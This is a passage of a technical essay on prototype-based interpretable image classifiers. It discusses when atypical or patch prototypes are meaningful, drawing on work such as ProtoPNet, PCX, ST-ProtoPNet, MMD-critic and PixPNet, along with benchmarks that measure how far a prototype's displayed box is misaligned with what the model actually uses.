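This kind of influence differs from a prototype's contribution to a score. In the hand-scored example, the juvenile prototype added 1.980 to the robin score, and deleting it from the finished model would remove exactly that amount. Leaving the juvenile's photograph out of the training data might change nothing, because projection would probably pick another juvenile from the same small cluster. Carlini and colleagues trained many ordinary classifiers of handwritten digits, each without one training example, and likewise found no statistically significant change in the predictions for individual test examples.

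Conversely, a mislabelled wren may shift the boundary between the classes during training and change several predictions without ever appearing as a prototype. The displayed prototype shows users what the model compared a photograph with, but finding bad training data requires influence estimates. Typicality rankings can narrow that search, though they don't explain any particular decision.

### When the nearest examples mislead

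The main objection to this approach is that people may find a pattern in the strongest matches that doesn't describe the rest. Research on individual neurons supports this concern. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, a language model. For one neuron, the top sentences from a set of questions on the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events with their dates, and those from novels described people handling objects.

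The illusion also appeared for randomly chosen directions in the latent space. Annotators found patterns in the top sentences for 82% of these directions and 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the latent space placing similar sentences close together, so the top examples for a direction resemble one another whether or not the direction is meaningful.

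A prototype is a point rather than a direction, so its nearest training examples all lie in one region. But the nearest neighbours of a random point would probably look alike too, so anyone who checks a prototype should run the same check on a few random points as a baseline, and repeat it on a second dataset.

Bolukbasi and colleagues compared top examples across datasets, while Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, compared strong and weak activations within one dataset. They set each neuron of an image classifier to zero in turn and measured how the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on 50,000 photographs. On average, the 15 photographs that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 0.258% of its total effect, though this was over eight times their share of the photographs. The top tenth accounted for 31%. One neuron responded most strongly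 to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) reports a similar change as activations weaken. Its automatic descriptions fitted the top 0.1% of photographs well, but the top 1% and 5% began to include quite different things.

Weak matches can matter for prototypes as well. Suppose the ten young robins have an average similarity of 3.927 to the juvenile prototype, and the other 190 robins an average of 1.980. The young robins then receive 39 points in total and the others 376, so about 91% of what the prototype adds to robin scores comes from the weaker matches. Some of these points don't affect decisions, because birds of other species also match the prototype weakly and receive points. Still, a user who looked only at the ten nearest photographs would miss most of what the prototype contributes.

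The remedy is to sample across the whole range of similarities. A program can divide the range into, say, five bands and show a few random patches from each, along with the number of photographs in the band. People can then propose a description, such as "speckled head", and others can test whether it predicts the similarity of new patches. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that judging just the top examples measures only the share of strong matches that fit the description. That share doesn't reveal speckled heads that the prototype fails to match.

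Random sampling is inefficient when the described feature is rare. If 1% of photographs contain it, a random sample of 50 has a 60% chance of containing none. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) show raters more of the pictures that activate a neuron strongly and that another model predicts will fit the description, then reweight the answers to correct for the uneven sampling. This cut the labelling cost about 30-fold, and a better way of combining unreliable ratings cut it about fivefold again. Together they lowered the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720.

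For the juvenile prototype, the top band might show young robins and young thrushes, while the middle bands show mostly adult robins with the same head shape. In that case, "juvenile" would describe the picture accurately but would be a poor description of what the prototype responds to.

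## When an atypical prototype still explains something

In the invented robin example, removing the juvenile prototype made the classifier miss seven more robins, and replacing it with an adult one recovered only one of them. An atypical prototype can therefore help a classifier in a way that a typical one can't. The conclusions a user can draw from it depend on why it is atypical. It may represent a subgroup, an exception or the edge of the class, or it may show what the other prototypes leave out.

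### Good examples of a subgroup

In the one-dimensional example, the darker juvenile is 3.33 away from the mean of all robins but only 0.5 from the mean of the two juveniles, so it is typical of young robins but not of robins overall. Everyday classes often contain subgroups like this. Love, Medin and Gureckis (2004) point out in *SUSTAIN* that spoons tend to be either large and wooden or small and made of steel, so an average over all spoons describes neither kind.

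In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023), Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues look for such subgroups in ordinary image classifiers. Their method, PCX, groups images by the features the classifier relied on. It runs after training without changing the classifier, so its prototypes aren't used to compute the output.

For each training image of a class, PCX calculates how much every channel in one layer of the network contributed to the class score. A simple way to do this is to multiply the channel's activations by the gradient of the score:

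$$\nu_i = \sum_{u,v} A_{iuv}\,\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial A_{iuv}}$$

Here $A_{iuv}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $(u,v)$ and $y_k$ is the score of class $k$. Dreyer and colleagues mostly use a related method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which gives very similar results in many networks. They then scale the list $\nu$ so that its absolute values add up to one, and describe all the lists of a class with a mixture of normal distributions:

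$$p_k(\nu) = \sum_i \pi_i\,\mathcal{N}(\nu;\,\mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

Each component of the mixture is a prototype with its own mean $\mu_i$, covariance $\Sigma_i$ and share $\pi_i$ of the class. PCX illustrates each prototype with the training images closest to its mean. For a new image, the difference $\nu - \mu_i$ shows which features the classifier used more or less than usual. In one example, the classifier relied unusually heavily on water and unusually little on the colour red when it predicted "flamingo".

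With eight components per class, the hens separated by colour and the polar bears by their surroundings. A single prototype for "fireboat" shows boats spraying water, and more prototypes are needed to show that the class also includes boats that aren't. The hen prototypes support the modest claim that some hens are black. PCX also counts the training images closest to each prototype, so a user can see how common black hens are in the training data.

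However, a well-defined cluster is not always a subgroup of the class. PCX found a cluster of tigers in the class "tiger cat" and a cluster of cats sitting in boxes in the class "carton". The classifier was using cat features to raise the carton score. A cat is a poor example of a carton, but this prototype may be the most useful one in the class because it exposes a mistake in what the classifier has learned.

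To test whether the mixture finds the right groups, Dreyer and colleagues pooled eight related classes, such as eight kinds of cat, and treated each class as a subgroup with known members. The prototypes assigned new images to the correct group 56.4%, 66.5% and 71.3% of the time for three networks, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When the researchers used the channels' maximum activations instead of their effect on the score, the figures fell to between 27.5% and 39.5%. Real subgroups are probably harder to recover, because the networks were trained to tell the eight classes apart but were not trained to distinguish black hens from white ones.

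In *Mixture of Gaussian-distributed Prototypes with Generative Modelling* (2023), Wang, Chen and colleagues build a mixture of this kind into the classifier itself because they consider single points too limited as representations.

### Exceptions

A subgroup can have just one member. SUSTAIN, Love and colleagues' model of how people learn categories, stores an exception as its own cluster. It begins with one cluster, centred on the first item, and adds another whenever the best-matching cluster predicts the wrong label. In their example, a learner who knows small birds and four-legged mammals mistakes a bat for a bird, then creates a new cluster for it after being told it is a mammal.

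The activation of cluster $j$ measures how well an item matches it:

$$H_j = \frac{\sum_i a_i^{\,r}\, e^{-a_i d_{ij}}}{\sum_i a_i^{\,r}}$$

For features with two values, $d_{ij}$ is 0 if the item matches the cluster on feature $i$, and 1 if it doesn't. The number $a_i$ is the attention given to that feature, and $r$ controls how much attention matters. Every $a_i$ starts at 1, so the activation is initially an average in which each match counts 1 and each mismatch counts $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$.

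Suppose a learner has one cluster for adult robins (red breast, no speckles, small) and one for thrushes (no red breast, speckles, large). The table shows what happens when the learner sees three more birds and attention stays at its starting value.

| Bird | Adult robin cluster | Thrush cluster | Juvenile robin cluster | Prediction | New cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juvenile robin | 0.579 | 0.789 | none yet | thrush | yes |
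| Another juvenile robin | 0.579 | 0.789 | 1.000 | robin | no |
| Very large adult robin | 0.789 | 0.579 | 0.368 | robin | no |

The very large adult is also an odd robin, but SUSTAIN doesn't create a new cluster for it because the model predicted its category correctly. Instead, SUSTAIN moves the centre of the adult cluster slightly towards it. Later juveniles shift the juvenile cluster in the same way, so that it gradually comes to represent an average young robin. If no more juveniles appear, the cluster still represents only the first one.

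Without labels, SUSTAIN adds a cluster only when the best activation is below a threshold, which Love and colleagues set at 0.5. The first juvenile's activation is 0.789, so it would join the thrushes. With labels, it becomes an exception because its label corrects the model's prediction.

Love and colleagues report that one set of parameters reproduced the main pattern in all the human experiments they simulated. This is decent evidence about people, at least for items with a few simple features. It doesn't carry over directly to ProtoPNet, which has a fixed number of prototypes and keeps no record of why each one ended up where it did. An odd prototype may have moved to correct an error, or may have drifted because the cluster cost never applied to it. Anyone who calls it an exception should be able to show which errors it prevents.

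### A single photograph of a rare bird

Exceptions matter more when rare cases make up a large part of the data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that accurate classification can then require memorizing single examples. (The paper, formally published in 2020, is also the source of the memorization score.)

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subgroups, some of them so rare that the training data contain only one example. If that example comes from a subgroup that makes up about one in $n$ cases, where $n$ is the number of training examples, memorizing its label will probably help with the next member of the subgroup. But the example may also be an outlier that will practically never recur, in which case memorizing it is useless. A learner can't distinguish these cases from one example, so it has to memorize both to get the best accuracy.

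The cost of not doing so depends on how common a subgroup is likely to be if it appeared exactly once:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{E\big[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{E\big[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subgroup, and the factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$ is proportional to the chance that the subgroup appears exactly once in $n$ examples. Feldman proves that a classifier's expected error exceeds the best possible error by at least $\tau_1$ times the expected number of training examples it misclassifies that are the only ones from their subgroup.

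In Feldman's numerical example, there are 50,000 subgroups, the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$, and the training set has $n = 50{,}000$ examples. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup, and each of these that the classifier fails to fit adds at least about $0.47/n$ to its expected error. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that fits none of them has an error about seven percentage points higher than the achievable 15%.

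The result assumes that the learner can't infer a single example's label from the rest of the data. If a mislabelled robin is similar to hundreds of correctly labelled examples, memorizing its label is unnecessary and may do harm.

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on image classifiers in 2020 and found that removing highly memorized examples from the training data lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare cases can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. But the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets, and that memorizing errors can hurt when there are many of them.

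The argument gives a good reason to expect that some atypical training examples are valuable. But it concerns labels that a model fits, and a network can fit an unusual robin through its encoder without having a prototype for it. The argument also implies that nobody can tell a valuable atypical example from a worthless one by looking at it. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of memorization, the useful ones differ only in that they change the prediction for some test example.

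### Cases near the border

The support vector machine is a better-known precedent for using boundary cases. It separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training examples. These examples, the support vectors, determine where the boundary lies, and they are often the hardest cases in the data. In *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that the cluster and separation terms in ProtoPNet's training loss instead push prototypes away from the boundary.

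Their network, ST-ProtoPNet, has two branches. One learns "support" prototypes near the boundary and the other learns "trivial" prototypes far from it, and the network adds the scores of the two. Each branch keeps ProtoPNet's usual costs and gets one new term. With $P_c$ for the prototypes of class $c$, all scaled to length 1, the terms are

$$\text{closeness} = \sum_{c<c'}\;\min_{p\in P_c,\,q\in P_{c'}} p\cdot q \qquad\qquad \text{discrimination} = \sum_{c<c'}\;\max_{p\in P_c,\,q\in P_{c'}} p\cdot q$$

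Training maximizes closeness in the support branch and minimizes discrimination in the trivial branch. Suppose the robin prototypes point in the directions 10° and 60° and the wren prototypes point in the directions 80° and 120°. The closeness term pulls together the least similar pair, 10° and 120° (dot product −0.34), and the discrimination term pushes apart the most similar pair, 60° and 80° (dot product 0.94).

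The table shows accuracy in per cent on bird photographs cropped to the bird, averaged over five runs.

| Base network | ProtoPNet | Trivial only | Support only | Two trivial branches | Two support branches | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 82.4 | 83.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 78.6 | 82.5 | 83.0 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 83.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.8 | 84.6 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 86.1 |

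Support prototypes did slightly better than trivial ones, and a mixture of the two did better than two branches of the same type. The differences were small but in the same direction for all six base networks that Wang and colleagues tried on the cropped photographs. On uncropped photographs, support prototypes did better with six of seven networks, but trivial ones did better with ResNet-152 (80.8% against 80.2%). On cars, the advantage of support prototypes was even smaller, and it disappeared with one network.

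More surprisingly, some of the trivial prototypes for albatrosses show the sea, even though they lie far from the border between classes. The support prototypes show heads and bellies. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network treats background as an easy pattern. In a separate test, they applied ProtoPNet's pruning rule, which checks whether a prototype's six nearest training patches come from its own class. The rule removed 701 trivial prototypes but only 409 support prototypes. If anything, the rule was stricter on the support prototypes, because prototypes near a border should have more neighbours from other classes.

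People might not find the support prototypes atypical. The head of an albatross can be close to a rival species in latent space and still look ordinary. Wang and colleagues did not test this, because they measured interpretability with outlines of the birds and avoided user studies, which they consider subjective.

The comparison with support vectors is also loose. In a support vector machine, examples far from the boundary have no effect on the result, whereas ST-ProtoPNet's trivial prototypes contribute to every score. Support prototypes of different species are also close together only relative to trivial ones. With VGG-19, the average cosine distance between support prototypes of different species was 0.73, or an angle of about 74°, compared with about 90° for trivial prototypes. They may remain this far apart partly because the closeness term covers all 19,900 pairs of species, including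 many that are easy to tell apart.

A boundary prototype can show how far a class extends, but a user needs to see what lies on the other side. For example, Wang and colleagues place a support prototype for the Laysan albatross, a picture of its head, next to the closest support prototype from any other species, the head of a sooty albatross. The first picture alone would just look like an albatross, but the comparison shows the user which species the model has to separate and where to look for the difference.

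### Showing what the prototypes miss

*Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) explicitly labels atypical cases as such. Its method, MMD-critic, summarises a dataset with prototypes and "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly.

The method measures how well $m$ prototypes $z_j$ represent $n$ examples $x_i$ with the squared maximum mean discrepancy. For a similarity function $k$, this is

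$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,i'} k(x_i,x_{i'}) \;-\; \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,z_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j,j'} k(z_j,z_{j'})$$

The first sum doesn't depend on the prototypes. The middle one rewards prototypes that resemble many examples, and the last one penalises prototypes that resemble each other. MMD-critic adds prototypes one at a time, each time choosing the example that lowers the total most. It then calculates, for each remaining example $x$,

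$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} k(x,x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} k(x,z_j)$$

If $f(x)$ is far above zero, cases like $x$ are more common in the data than among the prototypes, and if it is far below zero, they are less common. The examples with the largest absolute values of $f(x)$ become criticisms. An extra term keeps the criticisms from all being alike.

We can try this on the six robins, with $\exp(-\lvert x-y\rvert)$ as the similarity. If the summary has one prototype, that prototype is the middling adult at 9, and the strongest criticism is the darker juvenile, with $f = 0.235$. If it has two, the darker juvenile becomes the second prototype, and the strongest criticism is the moulting bird, with $f = 0.162$. So the juvenile's role depends on what else is in the summary.

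In a pilot study, people were best at assigning new pictures of animals to groups when they had seen both prototypes and criticisms for each group. This is only a rough indication, but it fits the idea that an atypical example, labelled as such, helps people learn how much a class varies. However, MMD-critic summarises data, and a criticism need not influence a classifier's score.

### Can any prototype be excused?

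An atypical prototype can play several legitimate roles, so someone defending a bad one can usually find a role that fits. The bare branch could stand for robins in winter, a mislabelled wren could pass as a boundary case, and a blurred photograph could be an exception. If each of four roles suited a randomly chosen photograph 30% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would suit it 76% of the time. People also find such explanations easily, as the annotators did when they saw patterns in most random directions of a language model. A defence that would have worked for almost any picture is therefore not evidence that a particular prototype is meaningful.

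The defence is harder to abuse if someone names the prototype's role in advance, the role recurs when the model is retrained, and removing the prototype worsens predictions on the inputs it supposedly covers.

Naming the role means writing down which inputs the prototype covers before checking how the model handles them. For the juvenile, this could be "robins without a red breast". Researchers may use the training photographs to write the description, as long as they test it on new ones. ST-ProtoPNet meets part of this condition automatically, because a prototype's branch determines whether it is supposed to lie near the border. PCX only specifies that each prototype represents some cluster. A person still has to look at the pictures and decide that the cluster consists of black hens.

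Researchers can check whether a prototype recurs by retraining the model from different random starting points. The latent spaces of separately trained networks aren't aligned, so researchers have to match prototypes by the photographs that activate them. They also need to know how often a similar prototype would appear by chance. If ten of the 200 training robins are juveniles, a model that picked its ten robin prototypes at random would include at least one juvenile 41% of the time. Finding a juvenile prototype in four models out of ten would therefore be no more than chance predicts, but random picking would produce one in at least nine models out of ten only about once in 500 sets of ten models.

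Dreyer and colleagues ran a weaker version of this check. They fitted five prototypes to different subsets of the data and matched them across subsets. With their preferred relevance method, the matched prototypes had average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.96. They used the same network throughout, so the result shows that its clusters don't depend much on the choice of images, but a retrained network might form different ones. Stability also fell as the number of prototypes rose, which is a particular concern for small subgroups because they tend to appear only when there are many prototypes.

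The removal test must check which inputs the model gets wrong once the prototype is removed. Without the juvenile prototype, the model misses seven of the 170 robins it recognised before. The test set has only ten juveniles, so seven robins picked at random from the 170 would probably include at most one. If all seven missed robins are young, "juvenile" is the right name for the prototype. If they are mostly adults with the same head shape, the prototype is useful but the name is wrong. When two prototypes cover the same birds, researchers should also remove both at once, because each may make up for the loss of the other.

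The evidence doesn't support interpreting the branch prototype as a subgroup of robins. The prototype would probably recur, because robins and branches are associated in the data, but removing it makes the classifier miss only four more robins and prevents 38 false alarms. This is what one would expect of a background feature, so the figures support the caption "background that raises the robin score".

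A one-off is harder to judge because, if no test photograph resembles it, removing it changes nothing. It then fails the test even if a similar bird would have turned up next year. Feldman's argument supports keeping such a case in the model anyway, but not telling users that it represents a rare kind of robin, because there is no evidence yet that the kind exists.

These conditions apply to claims about what a prototype represents. They don't affect the influence claim, which concerns one trained model and holds whether or not another training run would have produced the same prototype.

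## Whether an image patch can be typical of a class

An image patch shows a breast, a wing or a piece of sky, so it is not an example of a robin, even a poor one as a juvenile can be. Calling a patch prototype "typical" could mean that most robins have a part like this, that a bird with a part like this is probably a robin, or that the patch is a good example of the part itself, such as a clear picture of a robin's wing. A patch can have any one of these properties without the others.

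### Common parts and indicative parts

Suppose a dataset has 100 robins and 900 other birds, and unlike in the earlier examples, few of the other species have speckled young. The table gives invented counts for three parts.

| Part | Robins that have it | Other birds that have it | Probability of a robin if present | Probability of a robin if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckled breast | 10 of 100 | 1 of 900 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
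| Brown wing | 95 of 100 | 400 of 900 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Red breast | 80 of 100 | 8 of 900 | 0.91 | 0.02 |

A part is common if most members of the class have it, and indicative if most of the birds that have it belong to the class. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(\text{robin} \mid \text{part}) = \frac{P(\text{part} \mid \text{robin})\,P(\text{robin})}{P(\text{part})}$$

Psychologists call the probability on the left the part's cue validity. It is 10/11 for the speckled breast, even though only one robin in ten has one. For the brown wing it is 95/495, because many other birds have brown wings. The red breast is both common among robins and indicative of them, like the attributes that make an item prototypical in Rosch and Mervis's account.

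How indicative a part is depends on which other birds are in the dataset and how many. If half the birds were robins, and the brown wing were as common among robins and among other birds as before, a bird with a brown wing would be a robin with probability 0.68. A few birds can also change the estimate for a rare part a lot. If five birds of other species had speckled breasts instead of one, the probability for the speckled breast would fall from 0.91 to 0.67.

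The brown wing is less indicative of a robin than the speckled breast, but it gives a classifier more information about whether a bird is a robin. Averaged over all 1,000 birds, knowing whether a bird has a brown wing removes 0.079 bits of uncertainty, and knowing whether it has speckles removes 0.029. A bird without a brown wing is almost certainly not a robin, while a lack of speckles barely changes the probability.

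ProtoPNet's training favours common parts through its cluster cost and indicative parts through its separation cost. But the cluster cost counts only each image's closest match, so once a red-breast prototype matches the adults, a speckled-breast prototype lowers the cost just by matching the ten young birds. A finished model can therefore contain both rare and common parts, and it isn't possible to tell which are which from the patches alone.

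### Which property of the patch counts

The same displayed prototype could be rare or common depending on which property the model responds to, so counting the robins that have "this part" requires a description of the part. If the speckled-breast prototype responds to the speckles, ten robins have the part, but if it responds to the rounded outline of the breast, nearly all of them do.

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, devised a test for this. In one of their examples, a ProtoPNet prototype comes from a photograph of a white pelican, and a user can't tell whether it responds to the white neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's shape. In another, the network closely matched a prototype of green, dotted plumage from a spotted catbird to a patch of a different colour on another species.

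The test changes one characteristic of a photograph at a time and measures how much the similarity to the prototype falls.

| Characteristic | Change to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Hue | every colour shifts, so that a blue bird turns purple |
| Saturation | the program averages the photograph with a greyscale copy |
| Contrast | the program averages it with a uniform grey |
| Shape | pixels shift along a wave, both horizontally and vertically |
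| Texture | a filter smooths out fine patterns |

If $g_{jk}$ is the similarity between prototype $j$ and photograph $k$, and $\hat g_{ijk}$ is the similarity after changing characteristic $i$, the local importance of that characteristic is

$$\phi_{ijk} = g_{jk} - \hat g_{ijk}$$

Both similarities come from the same position in the photograph, so a match with a different patch can't restore the score. For the pelican, the hue and shape of the beak mattered. For the catbird, the match depended on texture, contrast and shape, and the green was unimportant, so someone who took that prototype to mean "green plumage" would have counted the wrong birds.

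To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average the local scores over the training photographs, weighted by similarity:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k g_{jk}\,\phi_{ijk}}{\sum_k g_{jk}}$$

The weights are there because most photographs don't contain the part, and changing those photographs has little effect on the similarity. The weights don't fully solve this problem for rare parts. Suppose that a prototype's similarity is 4 when its part is present and 1 when it is absent, and that smoothing the texture lowers the similarity by 2.5 when the part is present and has no effect otherwise. In the dataset of 1,000 birds, the general importance of texture is then 1.99 for the brown wing but only 0.11 for the speckled breast, although texture matters equally to both when they are present. The general scores can rank characteristics within one prototype, but differences between prototypes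 depend on how common the part is as well as how much the characteristic matters. Averaging over only the photographs that contain the part would avoid this.

The test can also miss a colour, so a low score for hue does not rule out that a prototype responds to colour. White feathers have almost no hue or saturation to change, and Nauta and colleagues left overall brightness unchanged because people recognise objects in both dim and bright light. If the pelican prototype responded to the whiteness of the neck, only the contrast test could reveal it, since blending with grey also darkens white feathers.

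### Which pixels a patch vector depends on

The model may also have used more than the patch in the box, or may not have used that patch at all. Each of the 49 cells in ProtoPNet's feature map depends on much more of the photograph than its own square, but the program displays a prototype as though the cell described only that square.

In a convolutional layer, each unit computes its value from a small window of the layer below. With windows of 3 × 3, a unit in the first layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels, and a unit in the second depends on 5 × 5. The pixels that can affect a unit are its receptive field, and its width $r$ grows with every layer:

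$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + (k-1)\,j$$

Here $k$ is the width of the window and $j$ is the distance in pixels between neighbouring units in the layer below. Pooling layers, which keep one value from each 2 × 2 block, double $j$, so the receptive field grows faster after each one.

In a network with five blocks, each made of two 3 × 3 convolutions and one pooling layer, the receptive field is 6, 16, 36, 76 and 156 pixels wide after the successive blocks. The network turns a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors. When the grid is enlarged to the size of the photograph, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, but the vector in a central cell depends on 156 × 156 pixels, almost half of the photograph. Most networks used with ProtoPNet are deeper than this.

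Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, calculated that in most of the networks used for earlier models of this kind, the average receptive field is the entire image. The lowest average was about 70% of the image, for VGG19. Yet the displayed box surrounds only the top 5% of the enlarged similarity map. A prototype displayed as a speckled breast may therefore describe a whole photograph, centred near the breast.

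Even the position of the box depends on the assumption that a cell in the top left of the grid describes the top left of the photograph. Carmichael and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this. If the network swapped the grid's rows and columns, every off-diagonal box would appear in the wrong place, but ProtoPNet would compute the same scores because it takes a maximum over all cells.

Their own design, PixPNet, uses only networks with small receptive fields and displays the exact region that can affect each patch vector. This doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright (2026) report that PixPNet classified 76.7% of bird photographs correctly and ProtoPNet 76.1%. PixPNet scored lower on how well the prototypes cover the annotated parts of a bird, with 0.250 against 0.443. But a prototype counted as covering a part only if its region overlapped more than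 a fifth of that part, so a small region could fail even if it lay entirely on the wing.

### Changing the pixels outside the box

A receptive field shows which pixels could matter, but some of them may have almost no effect, so a large receptive field doesn't prove that a box is misleading. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measure the effect directly. For each test photograph, they find the prototype with the strongest match and draw a box around the top 10% of its similarity map. They then search for small changes to the pixels outside the box that reduce the similarity as much as possible. If the match depended only on the contents of the box, none of these changes would reduce the similarity.

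They compare the original photograph $x$ with the altered one $\bar x$ in four ways. Activation change is the share of the similarity $g$ that is lost, and location change measures how far the box $b$ moves:

$$\text{PAC} = \frac{g(x)-g(\bar x)}{g(x)} \qquad\qquad \text{PLC} = 1-\frac{|b(x)\cap b(\bar x)|}{|b(x)\cup b(\bar x)|}$$

Both are averages over the test photographs. If a square box 80 pixels wide moves 20 pixels sideways, the location change is 40%. Rank change is the number of prototypes from other classes that overtake the original one, and accuracy change is the drop in correct classifications.

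Janusz and colleagues report recent results on birds. InfoDisent, like their own ProtoQuant, adds an explainable final stage to a pretrained network.

| Network | Similarity lost (%) | Box change (%) | Prototypes overtaking | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPool | 11.2 | 31.8 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| TesNet | 3.4 | 16.0 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
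| ProtoViT | 2.9 | 21.7 | 1.3 | 85.4 | 82.8 |
| InfoDisent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 13.7 | 83.7 | 67.2 |
| ProtoQuant (convolutional) | 6.8 | 11.7 | 0.3 | 87.9 | 86.2 |
| ProtoQuant (transformer) | 0.1 | 20.3 | 0.2 | 85.2 | 84.9 |

In ProtoPNet, altering pixels outside the box can weaken the strongest match by almost a quarter. Newer networks do better, but no single column is enough to judge them by. InfoDisent's strongest match hardly changes and its box does not move, yet its accuracy falls by more than 16 percentage points, so the alterations must affect its other matches.

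The first column is also hard to compare between designs, because they measure similarity on different scales. Suppose a patch vector and a prototype vector both have length 1, and the squared distance between them grows from 0.04 to 0.16. ProtoPNet's similarity falls 39%, from 3.256 to 1.980, while the cosine of the angle between the same vectors falls 6%, from 0.98 to 0.92. Sacha and colleagues attribute TesNet's good results mainly to its similarity function, which projects patches onto prototype vectors, because the results stayed about the same when they removed TesNet's special training terms. The difference in scale may explain part of TesNet's advantage. It can't explain all of it, because in TesNet fewer prototypes overtake the strongest one and accuracy falls less than in ProtoPNet.

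These are worst-case figures because the background changes were designed to weaken the match, unlike ordinary changes. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, instead added random noise outside the highlighted region. The similarities of the five strongest prototypes changed by an average of 3.7% for ProtoPNet, 44% for ProtoPool and 0.03% for PIP-Net.

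Schlinge and colleagues drew a box around the highlighted region using a method that traces the similarity back through the network to individual pixels. Under the noise, the box changed by 43% to 45% in all three networks, even in PIP-Net, whose similarities barely changed, so much of the instability must come from the method that draws the box. Janusz and colleagues likewise attribute the 20.3% in the last row of the table to the drawing method.

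Changing how the network is trained can reduce the problem. Sacha and colleagues run each training photograph through the network a second time with everything outside the box masked, and penalise differences between the two similarity maps. This made the matches more stable in all four networks they tried, with the largest gain in ProtoPNet. It also lengthened training by about 40%.

### Background and blank space

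Sometimes the box shows no part of the object. Lin and Wright trained ProtoPNet on FaceForensics++, a collection of real and manipulated face videos, to recognise the type of manipulation. They examined ten of the model's 50 prototypes and found that eight showed background and two showed cheeks. The model was correct 93.24% of the time.

The model seems unlikely to be using the background to detect manipulation, because the makers of the dataset produced the manipulated videos from the real ones, so a face and its altered versions appear against much the same background. The classification may depend mostly on the other prototypes, or the vectors at background positions may carry information about the face, which lies within their receptive fields. Masking the face and recalculating the similarities would help to decide between these explanations. If the matches at background positions then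 disappeared, the displayed patches would be misleading pictures of prototypes that respond to faces.

Lin and Wright propose a remedy that penalises a prototype if too much of its similarity map lies outside the object. With $a$ for the similarity at each position and $m$ equal to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the background share is

$$B = \frac{\sum (1-m)\,a}{\sum a}$$

and the penalty applies when $B$ exceeds a chosen tolerance. On birds, their network classified 80.8% of photographs correctly with a tolerance of 1% and 82.0% with a tolerance of 25%. They suggest that some background helps because the edge of a bird is informative and a patch that shows the edge has to include what lies beyond it. A rule that rejects every patch with background in it would therefore remove some good patches.

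Removing whole prototypes doesn't separate bird from background either. In Schlinge and colleagues' experiments, ProtoPNet's pruning step removed about 108 of 2,000 bird prototypes, but the share of background in the highlighted regions hardly changed. They conclude that many prototypes mix bird and background.

Blank space can be a sensible prototype. *ProteinPNet* (McConnell, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adapted ProtoPNet to images of proteins in tumour tissue and first tested it on artificial images. Each of the two classes had its own small pattern of connected dots, hidden among irrelevant patterns. The network classified the images perfectly in every training run. In most runs it learned both patterns, but in one run it learned only one and used white space to mark the absence of that pattern.

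A short calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the pattern of class A adds 4 to the score of A when it is present, and the nearest lookalike adds 0.5 when it is not. A blank patch occurs in every image and always adds 2 to the score of B. Images with the pattern then score 4 against 2, and images without it score 0.5 against 2, so both come out right. The blank patch is as common in class B as a part can be. It indicates nothing, because every image of class A has one too. But without it, the network would assign every image to A. (The network might instead have used vectors from blank regions that register whether a key pattern is nearby.)

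McConnell and colleagues compared learned prototypes with random ones on real images of two subtypes of lung cancer. Their network was correct 80.7% of the time. When they replaced its prototypes with randomly chosen patches and left the rest of the trained network unchanged, accuracy fell by 6.2 percentage points. Always guessing the more frequent subtype would be right 60.5% of the time, so the network kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The learned patches contribute something, but a network's accuracy is weak evidence that any particular patch is meaningful, as the bird classifiers with car prototypes also suggest.

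### Purity, consistency and stability

The standard dataset of bird photographs comes with marks for 15 parts, such as the beak, breast and wings. Researchers use these marks to score patch prototypes without asking people to judge each one.

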